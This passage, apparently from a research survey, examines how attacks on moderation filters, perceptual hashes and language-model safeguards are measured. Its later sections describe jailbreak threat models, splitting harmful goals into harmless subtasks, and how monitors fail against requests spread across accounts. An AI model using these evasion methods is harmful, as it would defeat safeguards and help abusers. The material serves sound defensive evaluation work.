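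On toxic text, the simple rules averaged 1.98. DeepWordBug averaged 1.03 at its stronger setting, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack only 0.35. As a rough adjustment, one can multiply each success rate on HSOL by the score as a fraction of 2. The simple rules then keep about 72%, while DeepWordBug falls from 85% to 44% and BERT-Attack from 57% to 10%. (The scores pool HSOL with the other toxic dataset, so these figures are only approximate.)

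The size of the change was a very poor guide to whether the abuse survived. On HSOL, BERT-Attack altered about 22 characters per tweet and usually destroyed the insult. The simple rules altered about 1,083, mostly by adding harmless text, and annotators found the insult intact almost every time. A researcher who capped the number of changed characters would have kept BERT-Attack and excluded the simple rules.

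The choice of attack also affects how good a defence looks. Chen and colleagues tested a 2021 defence that replaces suspiciously rare words with more common ones. On HSOL, it undid 85% of TextFooler's successful attacks but only 13% of those made with the simple rules.

The ranking was different on fake reviews, where DeepWordBug scored a perfect 2.00, the simple rules 1.78 and TextFooler 1.71. A fake review with a few odd words is still a fake review, whereas swapping in a synonym can easily spoil an insult.

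### Why misinformation researchers score the whole text

Researchers who study misinformation have more reason to care about the whole text. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark with four tasks: recognizing hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. They reason that a large enough change defeats the purpose of the text. But they saw no good way to choose a cut-off, because nobody knows how many words of a news story an attacker can swap before it loses credibility. They multiply three numbers instead:

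BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's output changes and 0 if it does not. A model trained to compare sentences estimates semantic similarity. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of character edits to the length of the longer text. The benchmark multiplies the three scores for each text and averages the products over all the texts.

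This avoids a sharp cut-off but still penalizes rewriting. A perfect paraphrase whose character similarity to the original is 0.5 can score no more than 0.5. In the test on hyperpartisan news, one paraphrasing attack changed the classifiers' answers for 82% of the articles but scored 0.00, because its semantic similarity averaged 0.09 and its character similarity 0.02. With similarities this low, the attack may well have ruined the articles, but it would have scored just as low if it had produced new articles with the same political slant.

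Przybyła and colleagues also read 80 successful attacks, the 20 with the highest scores in each task, and judged that 82.5% had kept the original meaning. Of the 14 that had not, eight were in rumours, five in fact checking, one in hyperpartisan news and none in propaganda. These 80 were the best-scoring results of a strong attack on the weakest classifier, so the failure rate for ordinary attacks is probably higher.

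Small changes in meaning matter in fact checking because one detail can decide whether a claim is true. One attack took a correct statement that a film dates from 1986 and changed the year to 1987. The new sentence is almost identical but false, so the classifier was right to change its answer. Such changes matter much less in partisan articles. In 13 of the 20 examples, the attack altered the meaning of a few minor sentences, but the rest of the article still conveyed the message.

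### Fewer attempts and freer rewriting

BODEGA originally put no limit on queries and let attackers see confidence scores. Under those conditions, BERT-Attack fooled the classifiers on 90% of hyperpartisan articles, using about 910 queries per article. Attacks can therefore succeed even on long texts if the attacker has enough attempts and feedback.

In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) limit attacks to 50 queries because they estimate that social networks let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. Within this limit, BERT-Attack did not fool the BERT classifier on any hyperpartisan articles, while rephrasing the text with a language model fooled it on 30% of them.

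They tested two versions of this approach. One submits the model's rephrasings whole, and the other takes small changes from them and applies as few as needed. The table shows the results against BERT on the two tasks with short texts.

| Task | Version | Success | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Whole rephrasings | 56.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
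| Propaganda | Small changes | 38.7% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| False claims | Whole rephrasings | 64.4% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| False claims | Small changes | 44.4% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

On propaganda, the version that fooled the classifier more often got the lower score. A propagandist would still prefer that version if the rephrased sentences were good propaganda, but Przybyła and colleagues did not test that. Two annotators compared the language model's attacks with older ones and chose the text that better kept the original meaning. They favoured the language model in 64% to 75% of the cases where they made a choice, depending on the task. When both judged the same pair and made a choice, they agreed 75% of the time. The researchers used human judges because automatic similarity measures had matched human opinion poorly in an earlier contest.

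*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), sets a looser condition for attacks that alter a claim. The claim must stay fluent and keep its label, so a false claim must still be false. This is meant to ensure that a system's mistakes reveal poor reasoning rather than trouble with garbled text. An attacker could still replace one falsehood with another, which suits someone who wants to spread confusion of any kind but not someone who wants to spread a particular rumour.

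### Paraphrases that a similarity cut-off would discard

Newer evidence shows how much a cut-off can matter for hate speech. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated HateBench, a 2025 study that attacked hate speech filters with texts written by language models. They altered 120 hateful texts to get them past three filters: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's omni-Moderation and an open model called TweetHate. They then read ten altered texts for each combination of attack and filter to check whether each still targeted the same group and was as hateful as the original.

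| Filter | Attack | Success | Average similarity | Queries | Same group | Equally hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Paraphrase | 84.9% | 0.55 | 18 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Perspective | TextFooler | 96.6% | 0.87 | 322 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| omni-Moderation | Paraphrase | 92.0% | 0.54 | 13 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| omni-Moderation | TextFooler | 99.1% | 0.87 | 310 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
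| TweetHate | Paraphrase | 88.3% | 0.55 | 14 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TweetHate | TextFooler | 97.5% | 0.90 | 207 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The similarity figures come from the Universal Sentence Encoder. On two further samples of 120 texts, paraphrases succeeded between 80% and 92% of the time, with average similarities from 0.45 to 0.57.

If a researcher accepted only paraphrases with a similarity of at least 0.8, most would probably be removed and the attack would look weak. But if 92% of paraphrases pass omni-Moderation and seven in ten of those are equally hateful, the attack works on about 64% of the texts. The seven-in-ten figure comes from a sample of only ten texts, and the original HateBench study, which checked more, found only 35% to 44% of paraphrases equally hateful. Even at 40%, more than a third of the hateful texts would get through as paraphrases the researcher had discarded.

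Most of TextFooler's output would pass the same cut-off, although between one and three of every ten texts now targeted a different group. Whether this change spoils the attack depends on the attacker. For omni-Moderation, the readers judged all ten TextFooler texts hateful, including the three aimed at a different group. An attacker willing to abuse anyone could use all ten, but only seven would suit a campaign against one religion.

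Becker and colleagues also ran a version of TextFooler that doesn't change words for identity groups. It succeeded 95.5% of the time against OpenAI's previous filter and 82.5% against the new one. This improvement in the filter didn't show up with ordinary TextFooler, which succeeded slightly more often against the new filter than the old one. The researchers suggest that ordinary TextFooler often gets through by changing the words for the group, in which case the filter may be right to pass the text.

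Another model might have kept more of the hate in its paraphrases. Becker and colleagues suspect that safety training led their paraphrasing model to soften the texts. Przybyła and colleagues had already noticed that language models tended to replace crude wording in misinformation with euphemisms.

### Counting what readers recognize

The studies so far mostly test whether an altered text matches its original. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the harmful message reaches a reader. It used texts whose visual presentation makes a harmful message noticeable to people, while moderation software tends to miss it. For an attack to count, the filter had to pass the text and people had to recognize the harm.

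When attackers had up to three attempts per message, the thirteen moderation systems caught fewer than 1% of the texts, while more than 86% of readers recognized the harmful content. When attackers had only one attempt, some systems did better, but none caught more than 17% of the texts in any category of harm.

The recognition figures come from a survey of 250 people. An earlier round with 120 others had narrowed down the types of text to test. Participants reported whether they saw anything harmful and then typed the words they had seen. The typed answers mattered because participants' own reports were unreliable. Some who claimed to recognize everything had found only a word or two, while others who claimed partial recognition typed the whole message.

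Participants knew they were looking for harmful language, so people scrolling through a social network would probably notice less of it. However, in separate surveys that used only harmless texts, people reported harm about 3% of the time, so the participants were not simply guessing.

Yang and colleagues also found that as the share of harmless words rose, the vectors representing these texts moved away from those of harmful texts and towards those of harmless ones. A sentence encoder would therefore probably give such a text a low similarity to the bare harmful message, and the meaning-preservation rule would exclude the attack even though most readers understood it.

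### What has to survive in each kind of content

A spam message must still convey the offer and give the recipient a way to respond. Recipients judge whether it does, and the spammer can count their replies. The spammer can trade fluency against the chance of passing the filter. Suppose a clumsy version passes 60% of the time and one reader in a thousand buys, while a polished version passes 20% of the time and four in a thousand buy. Per million emails sent, the clumsy version makes 600 sales and the polished one 800. None of the studies above measured responses to spam, so researchers do not know how heavily a real sales pitch can be disguised and still draw replies.

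Hate speech altered to evade moderation must still convey its hostility, and also its target if the attacker has a particular one in mind. Spelling and grammar hardly matter. The people the text attacks and its intended audience are the best judges of whether that meaning remains. Hired annotators are a reasonable substitute when the insult is plain, but they may miss a reference that the target would understand at once.

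Misinformation usually has to keep more of its original meaning. A false claim about a person must keep the person's name and the accusation, and readers must also find it believable. A fact-checker can judge whether the claim is still false, but only readers can show whether they believe it. A partisan article needs less precision because it can lose several facts and still keep its slant.

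## Image filters, from small pixel changes to free choice of picture

Platforms filter pictures as well as text, and researchers often test image classifiers under a visual version of the meaning-preservation rule. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, so that the new picture looks the same as the old one. Whether a real attacker has any reason to respect this limit depends on the safeguard. Someone re-uploading a known photograph has to keep it recognizable, but someone who would settle for any prohibited picture can choose a different one, and users of an image generator don't submit a picture.

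### What a pixel limit measures

A computer usually stores each colour value in a picture as a number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so the usual limit of 8 levels becomes 8/255. For an original picture x and an altered picture x′, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

where the left-hand side is the largest change to any single value. Another common measure is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

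These distances are a poor guide to what people see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is barely noticeable but usually produces a large distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show the opposite problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original. The noise was imperceptible, but any ℓ2 limit that allows it also allows the pineapple.

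If x is a picture of a goldfinch, a distance that matched human judgement would put every other picture of a goldfinch closer to x than any picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one. Text researchers have a similar problem with sentence encoders.

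### Matching a known picture

To catch copies of pictures already known to be harmful, platforms use perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash is a short digital fingerprint that should stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. If f computes the hash, s measures how similar two hashes are and τ is a threshold, an upload q matches a stored reference r when

s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ

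Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are two widely used perceptual hashing systems. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends in its *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse that certain online services use hash matching to find intimate pictures shared without consent. The British online-safety charity SWGfL says on its page *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* that platforms were to have measures in place by 30 September 2026. In its *draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice*, Ofcom asks for perceptual hashing unless a provider's set of hashes does not allow it.

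Gilmer and colleagues describe the attacker such a system faces. Somebody wants to harass a person by posting specific compromising pictures, so the pictures must still clearly show that person. But the attacker doesn't need to hide the editing, and neither does a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match. Both must preserve the content, and comparing the upload with an original makes sense because the filter is meant to do the same. But a limit on pixel changes rules out many edits that either attacker would be willing to make.

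Gilmer and colleagues used handwritten digits with altered backgrounds as a stand-in for the harassment pictures. An altered image had to show the original digit clearly, but the change could be as visible as the attacker liked. The defence that failed was the best available against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. They also drew random lines across the image, which required no knowledge of the model and typically took only six attempts to cause an error.

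Research on perceptual hashes has concentrated on less visible changes. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024) reports that the hashes it examines resist attackers who cannot see inside the system, if distortion and the number of attempts are realistically limited. A limit on attempts is plausible for someone uploading to a social network, but the pirate and the harasser can accept a lot of distortion.

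Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *CERTPHASH* (2025), introduced the first perceptual hash with a certificate, a mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within a bound for every input in a stated set. They tested it on everyday photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For the version with the strongest training, they proved that every test photograph would still match its original after any change of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

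CertPHash's proof does not cover rotation or cropping, which the paper treats as harmless edits and tests separately. The tests scored how well each system distinguished an edited copy from a different picture, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CertPHash averaged 0.98 over 16 kinds of edit, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for Apple's NeuralHash. CertPHash's score fell to 0.84 when cropping left only a 32-by-32 piece. An average suits accidental edits, but an attacker can choose whichever edit the system handles worst. CertPHash's scores also come from a version with weaker training, for which the proof at 8/255 covered only about 80% of the photographs.

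Protecting against pixel changes can weaken protection against visible edits, as happened with a newer defence called DualShield. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added DualShield to eight existing hashes. The platform slightly alters a picture before publishing it, to make later copies easier to match. When somebody uploads a picture, the platform compares many noisy versions of the upload and the reference and takes a majority vote.

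In the results table, "pixel attacks" shows how often an attacker with full knowledge of the system prevented a match, and "edited copies missed" covers ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and rotation.

| Hash | Pixel attacks: original | Pixel attacks: DualShield | Edited copies missed: original | Edited copies missed: DualShield | Unrelated pairs matched: DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
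| NeuralHash | 100.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOHash | 100.0% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| HybridHash | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| SSCD | 100.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| SimDINO | 100.0% | 43.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100.0% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| C-PDNA | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| C-PDQ | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

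DualShield made pixel attacks much less effective on every hash. But SSCD went from missing almost no edited copies to missing nearly a quarter, mainly after cropping and rotation. An attacker who doesn't mind visible edits would probably find the protected version of SSCD easier to evade than the original.

C-PDNA and C-PDQ are versions of CertPHash based on PhotoDNA and PDQ. C-PDQ has perfect robustness scores because it matches every pair of pictures, even unrelated ones, and it did so before Sun and colleagues added DualShield. Yang and colleagues had trained their PDQ version on handwritten digits, which may be why it cannot tell photographs apart.

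DualShield also has a certificate, which covers changes with an ℓ2 distance of up to about 0.3. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, turning a single black pixel white exceeds this limit. Sun and colleagues say that the hashes often withstand much larger changes in practice, and that attacks strong enough to succeed visibly degrade the picture. How much the degradation matters depends on the attacker; a harasser, for example, can accept it as long as people still recognize the victim.

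Their threat model assumes the attacker can get only the altered version the platform published. This is reasonable for a photographer protecting published work, but a former partner may well have the original file. Without the alteration step, attackers who could not see inside the system succeeded 18.0% of the time, only slightly less than the 20.6% for the undefended hashes. With both steps, they succeeded 1.3% of the time.

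Researchers have also produced certificates for some visible edits. Li, Weber and colleagues, in *TSS* (2021), described an edit as a function φ(x, α), where α might be the angle of rotation. They then looked for proofs that

F(φ(x, α)) = F(x)  for every α in a chosen range

Rotation changes most of the pixels, but the attacker chooses only one number, the angle. Li and colleagues certified correct answers for 30.4% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. They also covered blur, scaling, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast, along with some combinations. Random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced one undefended classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

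This is much closer to what the pirate and the harasser can do than a pixel limit is. But each certificate covers only the listed edits within the chosen ranges, and an attacker who only needs to keep the content recognizable can use other edits or exceed those ranges.

### Any picture of a prohibited kind

Hash matching recognizes only copies of pictures already in a database, so platforms use classifiers to find new prohibited pictures. Gilmer and colleagues call the relevant attacker a "content troll", someone who wants to get any objectionable content onto a social network. They say that tests of a defence should reflect the troll's freedom to start from any prohibited picture. Other attackers, such as email spammers, design pictures from scratch to get advertisements past filters.

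Against a content troll, a classifier's ordinary mistakes matter at least as much as its reaction to small changes. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen et al., 2024) measured these mistakes on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures in eleven categories. It used the F1 score, which is 1 if a classifier flags every unsafe picture and no safe ones. The average across eight classifiers was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Even the best classifier, based on OpenAI's GPT-4V, missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

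Some classifiers trained only on real photographs also did worse on AI-generated pictures, which more often had an artistic style or a grid layout. An attacker can get a picture in an unfamiliar style without altering an existing one. A limit on pixel changes would exclude such a picture because it is not a slightly altered version of another picture.

*SafeVision* (2025) compares nine existing classifiers, some of which are designed to detect only nudity or only weapons. No matter how well a nudity detector resists small pixel changes, it will pass a hateful symbol.

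If attackers can submit any picture, someone has to decide whether each one is prohibited. Three of the UnsafeBench researchers labelled their pictures by hand and reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also set aside 2,786 of the 12,932 pictures collected, mainly because they were too unclear to label.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, tried to avoid this difficulty by choosing a task with obvious answers. They proposed a contest in which a model must label a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any picture. An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees on what the picture shows and the model confidently gives the other answer, and a single success breaks the defence.

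A model that always abstained would never be wrong, so defenders also have to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Each team may submit at most ten pictures a day because human judges have to look at and label every attack. Researchers who use the pixel limit avoid this labelling.

The contest rules suit a content troll much better than a pixel limit does, though not perfectly. Prohibited pictures are often less clear-cut than birds and bicycles, so requiring judges to agree unanimously would exclude many borderline cases that moderators have to decide. The contest also counts both kinds of error, whereas a misuse attacker gains only when a prohibited picture passes.

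### Pictures made from a prompt

A text-to-image model generates a picture from the user's written description, called a prompt. A developer can check the prompt, check the picture before the user sees it, or train the model to avoid prohibited content. Qu and colleagues mention that Stable Diffusion's filter defines 20 sensitive concepts.

The attacker needs the picture to contain the payload, so the prompt's wording and meaning matter only if they affect the picture. An attacker who would accept any violent picture can respond to a blocked prompt by describing a different scene. One who wants a particular scene needs the picture to show it, but still has no reason to make the new prompt resemble the blocked one.

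A recent evaluation measures success in a way that fits this attacker. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains image models with a reward based partly on two detectors, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. Its evaluation uses detectors to estimate how often the generated pictures are inappropriate and how bad the worst ones are. Neither figure depends on whether one prompt resembles another.

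A model can learn to satisfy the detectors used in its training without becoming safer, so the evaluation also includes a third detector, Q16, that was not used in training. Q16 ranked the methods in the same order. This is useful evidence, but Qu and colleagues found both Q16 and NudeNet inadequate, so the detectors may miss some of the same pictures. A detector for inappropriate content also doesn't measure whether the user got the picture they wanted.

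Filters that read only the prompt seem to be weak. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) proposes checking for prohibited content while the model is still generating the picture, and also reports results for four existing prompt filters. Their average accuracy over two sets of tests ranged from 55% to 65%. The unsafe prompts used to train the new detector came from a collection of 4,703 human-written prompts in categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. Researchers can test a safeguard on a collection like this without treating any prompt as an altered version of another.

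An original prompt can still be useful as a record of what the user wanted. If a filter blocks a prompt and the user tries again, a researcher can check whether the new picture shows what the first prompt described. Requiring the two prompts to be similar would exclude a user who got the picture they wanted by describing it in unrelated words.

### Models that ignore a real change

Training a model to resist pixel changes can make it too stable, so that it gives the same answer even when the picture shows something else. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that neural networks overlook many changes that matter. The researchers could change what almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph showed without changing the network's internal activity. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded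 Adversarial Robustness*, found that this problem was worse in classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes than in undefended ones.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on human readers with the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Their software searched for pixel changes, within a set limit, that would turn one digit into another. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

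| Largest change per pixel | Changed by software | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

So a rule meant to keep the digit the same often allowed it to change. Tramèr and colleagues then tried the altered digits on a model certified for changes of up to 0.4. Its developers had proved that it would keep the right answer for at least 87% of the test images under any change within that limit.

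On the 100 digits altered by software, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. A model unaffected by the changes would get about the same results, since people had changed their answer for 37 of the 100. On the digits altered by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time.

The proof was mathematically correct. It guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, on the assumption that the correct answer would too. Where people saw a new digit, the guarantee produced an error:

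F(x′) = F(x) = y(x) ≠ y(x′)

Here F is the model's answer and y is the correct label. Other defended models had the same weakness. On the successful software-made alterations of size 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported accuracy of 60% against attacks of this size, agreed only 8% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this partly to the tidy training data. Because the digits are centred and straightened, a model can do well with crude clues, such as the number of bright pixels, which help to identify an 8 and survive large changes. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

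A stricter pixel limit would allow fewer edits that change the correct label, but would also exclude more harmless ones. The background changes that Gilmer and colleagues made were so large that a limit wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits. A defence that gave the same answer for everything within that limit would therefore get some of those pictures wrong.

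The digit experiments used limits far above 8/255, so they don't show that the usual limit fails for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite other work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print, and changes of 32/255 could blend one category of object into another. They also warn that small objects are a problem for ℓ2 limits, because covering or replacing one changes few pixels.

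This could matter for a moderation filter. Suppose an attacker adds a small hateful symbol to a harmless photograph, and a filter trained to ignore small changes passes both versions. Jin and colleagues defined an attack on text as a change that alters the model's answer but preserves the meaning. This attempt meets neither condition, but the attacker has still succeeded in getting the symbol past the filter.

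## Language model safeguards, where only the output counts

People who want harmful instructions from a chatbot do not publish their prompts, so no human reader has to believe or even understand them. The developer wants to prevent harmful output whatever the user types. A prompt therefore only has to lead the model to a useful answer, and it doesn't have to resemble an earlier prompt, read well or state what the user wants.

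That condition still rules out prompts the model can't understand, because those attacks fail even without a safeguard. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues gave models harmful requests in Welsh and Tamil. The models understood about 45% of the requests written as text but fewer than 3% of those shown as pictures of text.

### What the attacker can change

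Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define a jailbreaking attack as a method that turns a request x, which the model should refuse, into a prompt x′ with the same intent that the model answers. The attack succeeds if

J(M(x′), x) = 1

M(x′) is the model's answer, and J is a judge, usually another language model, that decides whether this answer is a harmful response to x. The definition mentions intent, but the test only compares the answer with the original request, not the two prompts with each other.

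Researchers use several threat models for language models, and these leave very different amounts of the original request in place.

| Threat model | What the attacker can change | What remains of the original request | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added string | The text around a fixed request | Every word | The prompt |
| Reworded request | Wording, language or format | Roughly the whole meaning | The prompt, or several turns of a conversation |
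| Semantic attack | Anything, if the result is fluent | The goal, which may only be implied | The prompt or the conversation |
| Split goal | Everything, including the number of questions | Nothing that a single question reveals | The attacker's mind |

Four of the five attacks that Boreiko and colleagues compared leave the request intact and add text before or after it. These attacks preserve its meaning better than most synonym attacks, although the added text is sometimes gibberish that any reader would find suspicious.

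A semantic attack might place the request in a story or lead up to it over several messages. The prompt can then differ so much from the original request that a similarity threshold might exclude it, but the answer may still contain exactly what the attacker wanted. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, point out that such gradual attacks still end with the model producing harmful text, which an output filter could catch.

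An attacker can split a goal into several harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. The model may never produce anything its safeguards should block, so this is not strictly a jailbreak.

### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined whether a filter can block text by its meaning. They first applied Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem does not strictly apply to real programs, because they run on computers with limited memory, but checking what they do is still difficult.

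Glukhov and colleagues' second result concerns filters that read only the model's output. If a filter allows some texts and forbids others, someone can devise a code that turns certain forbidden texts into allowed ones. If the model can apply any such code on request, and the user may know how to reverse it, an innocent-looking output could be a forbidden text in disguise. They require a filter to treat a disguised text like the original, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

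This worst case assumes that the model follows the coding instructions accurately, and it counts an output as forbidden if the user might be able to decode it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer.

Even a filter that judges every text correctly can fail if the attacker asks for the parts separately. Glukhov and colleagues write the harmful whole as

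w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

where each eᵢ is a permissible answer and S is the structure that joins them. One of their examples is a malicious program made of functions that all have ordinary uses. The attacker can request each function in a new conversation, and a filter that reads one conversation at a time never receives S.

The attacker needs to know S and which parts to ask for. In the extreme case, a user could request a dangerous document one letter at a time, but only if they already had it.

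*LLM Censorship* made this argument mostly from theory, and later researchers built tests around it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) starts from 101 hand-written harmful tasks and requires that no subtask be harmful in isolation, even though completing all of them achieves the harmful goal. This requirement is almost the opposite of the meaning-preservation rule, because the harmful meaning must be absent from every part.

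Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much splitting a goal helps an attacker who already has a weak model without safeguards. For a set of tasks T, they define misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with help from a strong model, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. To make a test, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing collection on hazardous knowledge so that they were more harmful. Filtering about 4,800 candidates left 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually get wrong and models with safety training tend to refuse. The table shows how often an attacker got the correct answer. "Best jailbreak" is the most successful of four methods that do not split the question.

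| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting the question made the biggest difference on GPT-5, the model most resistant to ordinary jailbreaks. GPT-5 refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48.3% of the smaller ones. On four of the seven models, however, an ordinary jailbreak did slightly better than splitting. Using the figures for direct questions as a baseline exaggerates the attacker's gain, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and random guessing would beat 1.3%. The weak model's score, which is near chance, is a fairer baseline.

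Brown and colleagues describe a real case in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do. They could ask for this help without mentioning the fraud.

A service can respond by looking at a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues found that this could help, but they assumed the user keeps the same account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). Suppose three accounts each send one harmless question. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the requests and account data are identical in both cases, a monitor that relies only on them cannot distinguish the two cases.

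Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

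A defence can work against an attacker who has only one attempt, if honest users who make the same requests have long-standing, recognizable accounts. The attacker's new accounts then stand out. But this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from what the service blocks. Sun and colleagues conclude that services need something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

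### Limiting how improbable a prompt may be

Since attackers can write any prompt they like, researchers have looked for other limits that would make attacks comparable. Boreiko and colleagues propose limiting how improbable the text may be. They use an N-gram model, which predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it by counting how often such sequences occur in a large collection of text. They chose N = 2, so their model considers pairs of neighbouring tokens:

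P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

C(v, w) is how often token w follows token v in their collection of about a trillion tokens, and C(v) is how often v occurs. They add 1 to every pair's count so that a pair missing from the collection does not get a probability of zero.

They then calculate the perplexity of every run of eight tokens in the prompt:

PPL = (∏ 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7)  for n = 2, …, 8

A high perplexity means a prompt's tokens rarely occur next to each other. A prompt is allowed only if its perplexity is below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

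Boreiko and colleagues tried five attacks on ten openly available models, using 300 harmful requests. Two of the attacks add improbable strings, and almost none of their original prompts passed the limit. The team then adapted all five attacks to the limit. The strongest, which adds a template and a string to the request, succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without the limit. PAIR, which uses a language model to reword the request fluently, succeeded 13% of the time either way. The adapted string attack was therefore far more effective than one designed to read well, even under a limit that favours probable text.

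A stricter limit helped more, but it rejected about 5% of ordinary text. With this limit, the strongest attack struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on one model, Llama 2 7B, in a smaller test with 50 requests. The original limit also treated languages unevenly. It rejected only 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 26.3% of their Spanish translations and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, while accepting all the Korean and Chinese ones. A harmful request typed in Finnish therefore often falls outside this threat model, even though writing one takes no unusual technique.

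The limit makes sense if the service actually rejects improbable text, because the attacker then has to get past that filter. It is a much less convincing description of what attackers want. Few of them care whether their prompts are probable, and those who write semantic attacks or split their goals can do so in ordinary prose.

### Keeping the meaning fixed on purpose

Broomfield and colleagues think a defence against every jailbreak is currently out of reach, so they return to semantic equivalence to define a smaller problem that researchers might solve. If a model responds safely to an instruction, it should also respond safely to the same instruction in another language or format, or spread over several messages. They call this structural safety generalization.

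To make the idea precise, they pair each input x with an input y that means the same and is equally harmful. A model is safe for a collection of such pairs if

M(x) is safe  ⟹  M(y) is safe

for every pair, and likewise from y to x. They suggest concentrating on attacks that people can understand and that work on several models and for many harmful goals. These restrictions make experiments easier to interpret. If one version works and the other fails, the difference must come from the form, since the meaning is the same.

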